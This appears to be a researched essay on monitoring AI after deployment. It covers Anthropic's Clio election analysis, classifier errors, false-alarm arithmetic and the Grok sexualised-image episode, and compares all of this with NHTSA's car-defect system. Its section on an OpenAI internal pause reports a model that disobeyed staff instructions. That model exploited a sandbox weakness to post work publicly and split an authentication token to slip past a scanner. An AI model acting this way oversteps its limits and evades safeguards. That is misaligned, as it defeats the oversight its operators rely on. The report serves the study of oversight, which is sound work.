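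Anthropic needed this filter because few people discussed the election with Claude. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% in the last weeks before the vote. Even at 1%, a random sample of a million conversations would include only about 10,000 about the election. If one in 1,000 of those broke the rules, Clio would have ten violations to analyze, perhaps on ten different topics.

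To collect 100,000 election conversations at that rate, the company would have to screen ten million. Screening them would cost roughly $3,000 at Claude's 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation.

The safety team read the resulting clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the American political system or help with academic data analysis. Others led the team to run Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and remove some accounts. Most of the election-related activity that led to removals was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

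Anthropic's rules already banned campaigning, so a classifier could have screened for it. Neither of the company's accounts describes an election harm that nobody had foreseen. There may have been none, or the filter may have excluded it. For example, a propagandist who wanted biographies for 500 invented Americans might never mention politics. Clio's summaries can also miss the significance of recent news, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, so they might not show why a day-old rumour about a candidate matters.

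Lawfare welcomed the monitoring but called its timing "better late than never", because Anthropic did not use Clio for elections until the United States voted. The European Union had already held its parliamentary election in June.

The small share of political conversations doesn't show that the risk is small. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, a later analysis, also found that politics accounted for about half a percent of conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Its author, a former adviser to Facebook, recalls executives there pointing out that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still felt that Facebook could influence elections.

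When Anthropic described its plans for the midterm elections in April 2026, it was already using classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It also had 600 test prompts, half of them harmful requests, modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Tech Policy Press notes that the company had tested its models, without the standing instructions and monitoring it adds later, to see whether they would help run a campaign autonomously.

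Some safeguards don't depend on finding abusers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now gives American users registration deadlines and voting locations that a partner organisation compiles with election officials.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. For each cluster, they compared Claude's average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

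The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would mean that they always rose together in a straight line and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers then examined clusters where the systems disagreed.

| What people asked for | How the classifiers responded |
|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed them |
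| An uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% |
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged them wrongly |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged them wrongly |
| Programming help related to security or networks | Flagged several harmless clusters |
| Help choosing a profile picture | Flagged them too often |

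Some of these errors are easy to understand. For example, a Dungeons & Dragons character's statistics list weapons, targets and damage, which a classifier could mistake for a plan to hurt someone. Tamkin and colleagues used such findings to improve the classifiers.

The 60% and 31% figures are harder to interpret. Some conversations in those clusters may not have broken the rules, and Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers did not flag. Anthropic also had other classifiers that the comparison left out.

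The researchers treated Claude's concern score as the correct answer. They had some basis for this, since the scores agreed well with human judgements of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). But Anthropic built both systems, so they may miss the same harms. If both failed to flag a harmful kind of conversation, its cluster would look safe and nobody would have a reason to inspect it.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

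Harmful conversations, like users planning an attack, can be rare enough for false alarms to far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 99% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

P = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of conversations that are harmful (0.00001), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false alarm rate (0.001). P is about 0.0098, so only about 1% of flagged conversations are harmful.

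In ten million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the classifier would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 337 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. If the system blocked flagged conversations automatically, it would interrupt about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

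Lowering the rate of false alarms helps a great deal, even if the detection rate stays at 99%:

| False alarms among harmless conversations | Total flags in ten million | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 200 | 50% |

A developer could also run every flagged conversation through a second classifier. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 harmful conversations and ten harmless ones would remain, so 91% of the flags would be correct. Two classifiers built from the same model would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

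Clustering and account summaries direct attention to places where harm is common. In a cluster where one conversation in ten was harmful, 99% of the original classifier's flags would be correct. This works only for harms that occur together, such as a spam network's requests or a click farm's clicks.

### A pause during internal use at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which its staff had begun to use under observation. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, but it had also behaved in ways the existing tests had not revealed.

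In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment, was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then uploaded its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several record-breaking entries used it.

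In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them while running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

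OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately. If the sequence seems likely to cross a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

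OpenAI tested the new safeguards by repeating a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the company may have underrated its severity.

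OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. It doesn't say how many sessions this covers or what share of misbehaviour the monitor detects. The finding also covers only internal use of one model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

Even so, the episode is strong evidence that using a model for real work reveals faults that tests miss, even when the public isn't using it. Internal use was enough because the danger came from the model's persistence, which ordinary tasks could bring out.

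### Grok's public images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

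Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Their newspaper, the New York Times, and the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated how many were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
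|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | A random 20,000 from 11 days starting on 29 December |
| Images counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center's analysis also relied on AI and gives a count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample.

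The two estimates differ mainly because they measured different things. With a sample of 20,000 images, the sampling error in the center's 65% is less than a percentage point. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Neither method could determine how many images showed real people who hadn't consented, and the center also counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

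This harm was visible in single images on a public account, so finding it didn't require a clustering tool. A tester could have checked in advance whether Grok would undress somebody in a photograph. Neither X nor xAI answered the newspaper's questions, so it isn't clear what they had tested or when their staff noticed.

X responded slowly. Britain's top technology official demanded urgent action from the company on 6 January (Fortune, 2026). X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. It imposed wider restrictions on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The newspaper estimated that Grok had been posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so acting one day sooner would have spared many people. OpenAI, by comparison, began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update four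 days after starting to release it.

Governments could press X to act because the evidence was public, but the pressure varied by country. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the United States with little intervention.

Outsiders could count the images only because Grok posted them publicly. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Even public posts can be hard to study. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research into these images. Musk's company had also sued the center in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

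### Harm that leaves little trace

Monitoring is much less likely to catch somebody who asks for help with one terrible act. If a developer analysed one million of its ten million daily conversations, a single conversation would have a 10% chance of being in the sample. Even then, Clio might group it with 99 harmless ones. If each harmless conversation had a concern score of 1 and the harmful one had a score of 5, the cluster's average would be only 1.04. Developers have to rely on classifiers to find such cases, and classifiers produce many false alarms.

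Intent is also hard to judge from text. A security tester and a burglar may both ask how to open the same lock, and the burglar has a reason to pose as a tester. Looking at everything an account does can help, but a patient criminal can mix harmful requests with ordinary work.

Monitoring also misses what happens outside the conversation. During the 2024 election, Anthropic could see that a user had asked for campaign material, but it couldn't tell from its conversation records whether any voter read it. With agents, the developer sees more, because the model itself clicks the button or sends the message. But the developer still may not learn what happened to the person who received the message.

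Someone can also split a harmful project between models from different companies. A fraudster might have one model compile a list of elderly investors, another write a letter from a fictitious bank and a third translate it. Each company would see only a routine task unless they compared records. Sharing the names of banned users would not help if no company had a reason to ban the fraudster.

Some use never enters the analysis, including whatever people do with their own copies of an open-weight model. Anthropic also excluded some organisations from Clio because it could not retain their data. These organisations may be less likely to abuse Claude, but a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password could still do so through an organisation's account. A classifier can check a conversation as it happens without a stored copy, but finding a pattern over several weeks requires some record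 of earlier conversations.

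## How cars are watched after they are sold

For most of the car's history, manufacturers learned little about a vehicle after selling it, because it sent them no data. The American system for finding dangerous defects therefore depends on reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects from owners, dealers and the police.

### What happens before sale

NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but it relies on manufacturers to certify their own cars and doesn't approve new models. It buys some cars from dealers to test against these standards, and can require a recall if they fail.

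Separately from these legal requirements, NHTSA gives cars crash ratings of up to five stars. All the rated cars already meet the legal minimum. The tests show how well a new car protects dummies in a few kinds of collision, but they can't show whether a part will fail after six years in Florida's heat.

### From a complaint to a recall

Some Ford Super Duty trucks from the 2017 to 2019 model years had power tailgates that could open while the truck was moving. The case was one of 35 that government auditors sampled for DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). The office is the internal watchdog of the Department of Transportation (DOT), to which NHTSA belongs. Its audit describes how a fault like this one gets from a complaint to a recall:

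1. **Collecting data.** NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation gathers complaints from owners and data from manufacturers. It also uses news reports and information from emergency crews and foreign governments. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints.
2. **Reviewing data.** Staff look for complaints that might describe a safety defect. In 2019, 43% of them needed a closer look.
3. **Reviewing the issue.** An investigator estimates how often the fault occurs and how badly it could hurt someone, and rates it green, yellow or red. A second score ranks it against other open issues. Managers discuss the most serious issues at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the office's director decides whether to investigate.
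4. **Investigating.** Investigators begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they ask the manufacturer for technical documents and records of complaints. If they need to know more, they move to an engineering analysis, with inspections, vehicle tests and surveys of owners. Ford recalled the trucks during the preliminary evaluation, so the investigators closed it. If a manufacturer refuses, a panel of specialists reviews the evidence, and NHTSA can order the recall.
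5. **Managing the recall.** The manufacturer tells owners about the defect and offers a free repair or another remedy. NHTSA tracks how many owners respond. In the Ford case, it opened another investigation in 2021, into an alleged defect in the repair itself.

Few recalls involve a formal investigation. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 88 investigations, because manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal discussions, knowing that the agency can order one.

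NHTSA also compiles a census of fatal crashes on public roads, which is useful for studying drink-driving or seat belts but poor at revealing a single defective part. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) puts American road deaths at nearly 40,000 a year. If those deaths were independent, chance would typically move the yearly total about 200 above or below its average. A defect that killed ten people a year would not be noticeable in the total, so investigators have to look for patterns in particular models and parts.

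### Why the regulator came to rely on recalls

Congress meant the 1966 law to force manufacturers to adopt safer technology and did not originally intend the regulator to spend most of its effort on recalls, according to the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Until 1974 the regulator mainly wrote standards, some of which required equipment that manufacturers had not planned to develop and didn't expect to help sell cars.

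Manufacturers challenged these standards in court before they took effect, and the agency suffered heavy defeats. Many drivers were also furious at being told to wear seat belts. Judges were much more willing to support recalls, and Congress gave the agency more power to order them. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing standards.

Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change to American legal culture, in which they think there is suspicion of telling companies in advance how to design a product but little objection to punishing them once it has hurt people. A standard is also harder to defend in court than a recall, because the agency has to predict the standard's costs and benefits for every future car, whereas it can defend a recall by pointing to a part that has already failed.

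NHTSA began writing more standards again around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. But the new standards largely required equipment that manufacturers were already adding, such as electronic stability control, which helps a driver avoid skidding. This kept the agency out of court. Mashaw and Harfst believe that deferring to the industry's timetable for airbags probably led to more deaths.

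The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support claims of a decline in standards and a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that broad statistical studies lack good measures of what an agency achieves, and that the agency's own record is more informative.

In some recent years NHTSA recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new, yet Mashaw and Harfst see no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall road safety. Recalls could still be saving lives, since preventing ten deaths a year would not noticeably change the national total. But the lack of a visible effect suggests that recalls are a poor substitute for standards that make every car safer.

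### Firestone tyres and the reporting law of 2000

In August 2000, Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them on the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. The tread could peel off at high speed, which sometimes caused the Explorer to roll over. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths.

The federal standard was based on laboratory tests of new tyres, but the treads generally separated after several years on the road, often in hot weather. The insurer State Farm noticed a pattern in its claims and told NHTSA in 1998. The agency didn't open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station's report had prompted more owners to complain. By then Ford had begun replacing the tyres in other countries.

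Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which authorised NHTSA to require early-warning data from manufacturers. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes the requirements. Every three months, manufacturers report the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims about certain parts. They also report every claim of death or injury, and they must tell NHTSA when they recall a similar vehicle abroad.

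### The General Motors ignition switch

The new data did not prevent the next disaster, which involved a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, turning off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the total reached 8.7 million. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

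A crash test would not reveal the fault if the switch stayed in the correct position, because the airbags would then work normally. But measurements before the cars went on sale had shown that the switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed, and an engineer approved it anyway.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had received data about GM's ignition switch as early as 2003. Some reports described the fault specifically, but others were vague or filed under different categories. In 2007 GM sent the agency a state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had identified the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not deployed. Two NHTSA staff members reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. Officials later said they had been unsure when the airbags were supposed to deploy.

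In November 2007 the defects office decided not to investigate the airbag failures and did not record why. A senior official asked for more information, but the person responsible for watching the issue left in 2008 and nobody took over.

The explanation eventually came from a lawsuit. The family of a woman killed in a Cobalt in 2010 hired an engineer, who compared switches from different cars and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. This had made the older, faulty switches hard to tell from the newer ones.

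### Takata's ageing airbags

An airbag inflator burns a chemical propellant to fill the bag with gas. The Japanese company Takata used ammonium nitrate, which can deteriorate over years of heat and humidity. The damaged propellant burns too fast and can burst its metal container, throwing fragments at people in the car. By January 2023, ruptures had killed 24 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to NHTSA figures cited by the DOT Office of Inspector General.

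A new airbag inflator could pass a test that the same inflator would fail ten years later. Laboratories can imitate ageing by repeatedly heating and cooling a part, but they have to choose conditions that match a hot car park in a humid state. Takata also gave carmakers false test data and pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017.

People discovered the problem when airbag inflators ruptured in cars on the road, but it took years to establish how many cars were affected. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 vehicles because the company thought the cause was a limited manufacturing fault. Further ruptures led to larger recalls, and in 2016 NHTSA concluded from three independent investigations that ageing was the main cause. The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators.

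### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's fraud concerned pollution, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates. Unlike NHTSA, the EPA must certify a new model before a company can sell it. The approval process failed because software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software reduced emissions during the test and allowed far more on the road.

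Owners were unlikely to report the excess emissions, because a driver can't tell how much nitrogen oxide a car emits. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. The organisation that paid for the study had expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean.

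The researchers published their results in 2014, and regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen before it admitted the deception. In September 2015 the EPA announced that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. Repeating the laboratory test on all of them would not have exposed the fraud.

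### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Many newer cars can send data to their manufacturers, which helps them learn about crashes. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Fodouop considers the order overdue because such crashes had killed ten people in five years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had also criticised NHTSA for leaving too much to manufacturers.

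The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in certain conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

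| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report required | Five days |
| Only property damage | No report required | The 15th of the next month, with exceptions for some minor damage |

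Companies must report even crashes they haven't verified, so that NHTSA learns of them while the evidence is fresh. A company that breaks the order can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

There was speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA instead relaxed it by ending the one-day deadline for some reports, exempting many minor collisions from reporting, and no longer requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

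The order still produces a lot of data. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the order names 106 companies and will generate about 9,574 reports a year. Roughly 3,700 of these will cover crashes involving Level 2 systems, 5,400 will cover crashes involving automated driving systems, and the rest will be updates. NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, and it publishes most of the data every month.

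The data can't show which company's cars are safest, because companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 20 in two million. The first company has five times as many crashes, but its crash rate is only a fifth as high. Mileage figures alone would not be enough to compare death rates, since RAND's researchers calculated that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a low one.

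NHTSA has declined to require mileage figures. It regards its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rate safety, and it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for finding dangerous faults, but the public also wants to know whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, and that comparison requires mileage.

Differences in technology also distort the crash counts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch. The second company may never learn that its system was on during a crash. A low count can therefore mean that a system is safe or that its maker doesn't hear about many of its crashes.

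Fodouop criticizes NHTSA for asking for written descriptions of crashes when an automated car can record a terabyte of data in under an hour. He wants the agency to use this data to reconstruct crashes in simulations, and to revise its safety standards after each crash. Engineers could learn much more from a reconstruction than from a written description, but NHTSA would first have to build the expertise to make one.

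The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected suggestions that companies report near misses, because of the extra work. On 8 July it wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency's head told companies to fix the problem quickly. NHTSA found the pattern even though the order doesn't require a company to report that its car blocked an ambulance if there is no crash.

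### What auditors found at the regulator

The inspector general has audited NHTSA's defects office repeatedly since 2002. In 2015 the auditors found serious weaknesses in the early-warning data that Congress had required after the Firestone recall. Manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could be reported as an airbag, seat or electrical problem. Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire.

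NHTSA could inspect companies' records to check their reports, but had never done so. The director of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer had left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted this in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to send required data for about ten years, though NHTSA had discovered the omission in 2004. Companies have also deceived the agency. The DOT Office of Inspector General told Congress in 2014 that Toyota had forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing information about defects.

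NHTSA also made poor use of the information it received. It received about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90% of them at initial screening. Half the screeners told the auditors that they didn't consistently search for similar complaints. The office had not worked out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defects, so it couldn't distinguish a real trend from chance. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a plan to train its staff but had still not carried it out.

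By 2021 the office had 88 full-time staff in its main divisions, up from 54 in 2016, but it was opening no more investigations than before. It was also slow to finish them. In the 2023 audit, 33 of the 35 sampled investigations had missed their time targets:

| Type of investigation | Target | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 |
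| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 |
| Petition from the public | 120 days | 339 | 175 |
| Check on an earlier recall | 120 days | 488 | None sampled |

The later figures look better, but they come from only eight investigations, and the 307-day figure comes from a single case. Four of the eight were still open when the auditors counted the days.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also found that 41% of 182 issues under review lacked the score that should have determined their priority. In one case, NHTSA decided not to investigate a possible defect because it expected the manufacturer to act after their discussions. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall discussing the problem.

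A manufacturer can issue a recall before NHTSA finishes investigating, so a slow investigation doesn't always delay one. Slow investigations matter most when the manufacturer disputes the defect or hopes the agency will lose interest. NHTSA accepted 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations in full, and said it would set more realistic deadlines where necessary and improve its records.

The agency took on more work with automated vehicles while it was still correcting these weaknesses. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing them (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, although they don't meet parts of eight federal standards. It attached conditions, which it can update as the technology develops (Hunton, *NHTSA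 Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

NHTSA has also begun a three-year project to gather data for the first federal standard on how well automated vehicles drive. Until that standard exists, the agency will depend heavily on crash reports and recalls to find dangerous driving software. The crash-reporting order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or makes its requirements permanent, as it plans to.

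## Where the comparison with cars holds and where it fails

People who compare AI with cars usually want AI to have something like a crash test, which is independent of the manufacturer and gives a result buyers understand. They seldom think of NHTSA's slow investigations.

### Who compares AI with cars, and why

Frazier makes the most detailed case. He traces crash research back to academics who published specific findings on how cars injured people. Carmakers soon added safety door latches without being ordered to. In 1959 insurers adopted the same approach and founded IIHS. Frazier wants his AI consortium to follow this pattern, so that regulators have evidence before they write rules.

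IIHS keeps changing its frontal crash tests, partly because carmakers learn to do well on the old ones. A body that tests AI models would have to do the same, but it would also have to choose what to measure. Frazier's example of a suitable test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that indicates progress towards human-level AI. These puzzles don't measure safety as a crash test does, because a model could solve all of them and still help someone commit fraud.

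The consortium would also need money. IIHS's funders pay for crashes, so they gain when cars become safer. Frazier suggests that insurers could fund the consortium if a market for AI insurance develops, or that the largest AI companies could pay into an independent trust. Insurers would have better incentives than the companies. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) warns that industry-led consortia may favour rules that are expensive to follow, which gives large companies an advantage. That warning now applies to Anthropic too, since Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, based on the American securities industry's self-regulator.

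Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also makes the comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for now, because the economy depends on them and they can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Axios covered the essay in June 2026 in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. This proposal is much closer to aviation regulation than to car regulation, since NHTSA doesn't approve new car models.

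American legislators have borrowed the language of car safety more than the system of regulation. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, calls for "safety brakes" on high-risk AI, such as a right to have a person review a decision. Their later bill has more in common with drug approval than with the rules for cars. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

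Fewer people draw the comparison with what happens after a car is sold. The blog post *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* does, and calls for AI companies to correct dangerous defects and pay for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and reduced. It predicts that the threat of lawsuits will improve companies' conduct before any case reaches court. That threat didn't work in time at General Motors, where a lawsuit exposed the faulty ignition switch only after people had died.

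### What corresponds to what

| Cars | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Crash test | Pre-deployment testing | A car has one main use, while a general-purpose model has thousands |
| Driving on public roads | Conversations and agents' tasks | Some users try to make the model cause harm |
| Complaint to NHTSA | A user's report to the developer, or incident reporting | The developer may already have a record of what happened |
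| Defect investigation | Review of a cluster or an account | The company usually investigates its own product |
| Recall | A corrected model, or a return to the previous one | The repair can reach every user within days, unless the model is open-weight |
| Miles driven | Number of conversations, or hours that agents work | Conversations vary far more in risk than miles do |

### What the comparison gets right

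A crash test reproduces a few collisions under fixed conditions, while drivers encounter many kinds of roads and weather. Tests of AI are similarly limited. The UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, writes that independent evaluations can give a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

Even engineers who have studied traffic for years can fail to imagine what happens on the road. In McKinsey's *'The inflection point has arrived'*, Saswat Panigrahi of the robotaxi company Waymo recalls a car in Phoenix going 60 or 70 miles per hour over the speed limit. He hadn't known that people drove like that. Panigrahi credits simulation with most of Waymo's discoveries, but the company had to see such a driver before it knew to simulate one. OpenAI's replay of past conversations has the same limit.

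The comparison also holds for faults that show up only across many cases. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes phantom braking, in which an automated car brakes hard for no obvious reason. Nobody had predicted it, and experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely, which could plausibly explain any one collision. But by May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two Tesla models. Similarly, a request for search-engine keywords looked innocent to Anthropic on its own, but not when hundreds of accounts made it.

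### A product without a fixed use

A crash test measures a danger that engineers already understand. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argues that testers can be fairly confident about how, and in what conditions, people will use drugs and engines. Testers of a general-purpose model lack that confidence. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prefers to compare AI with electricity, which has so many uses that they are hard to list.

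Ng, a computer scientist, told the US Senate that fears of an AI catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". His comparison of AI to electricity still leaves room for testing, because an engineer can certify a kettle as safe even though nobody can certify electricity itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly wants testers to work with each industry's regulators and examine products where people use them. This would suit a hospital's note-taking tool, but it would be harder with a chatbot that one person consults about a rash, a contract and a divorce on the same day.

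Testers can measure a few serious dangers without listing every use. Amodei's four are comparable to the collisions that IIHS chooses, and a model's result on them could be as informative as a crash rating. But a good result wouldn't be evidence about flattery or medical spam. The British institute was careful about this in 2024, when it declined to call systems safe or unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It also didn't disclose which models it had tested, so buyers couldn't use its results as they use star ratings.

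The version people use may also differ from the one tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override its safeguards. A company could even submit one version for testing and release another. NHTSA guards against this by buying the cars it tests from dealers. AI evaluators could similarly test released models through ordinary accounts, in addition to testing any earlier version the developer gives them.

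### Users who attack the product

AI models differ from cars in that some users deliberately look for a model's weak points and tell others what they find. Drivers can be drunk or careless, but crash barriers aren't designed to hit a car at its weakest point.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 requests on some subject. If a million people each make one request in their own words, about 100 of them will get a harmful answer. If somebody then publishes a wording that always gets a harmful answer and 5,000 people each use it once, there will be 5,000 more harmful answers, although the model hasn't changed. A failure rate measured before release can't predict this increase, because the increase depends on what attackers discover and how widely they share it.

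Unlike a crash test, usage monitoring can detect the pattern that appears when thousands of people use the same trick to misuse a model. The developer can then add a classifier to block it. Attackers will look for another trick, so the developer has to keep finding and blocking new ones. A carmaker that replaces a faulty switch doesn't have this problem, because nobody is trying to get around the repair.

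### Who holds the records

Unlike the maker of an ordinary car, a developer that runs its own model receives every request and can look for faults before anyone complains. Tamkin and colleagues studied a million conversations with Claude, which is something like having a record of a million car journeys. NHTSA's investigators have never had such a record for ordinary cars.

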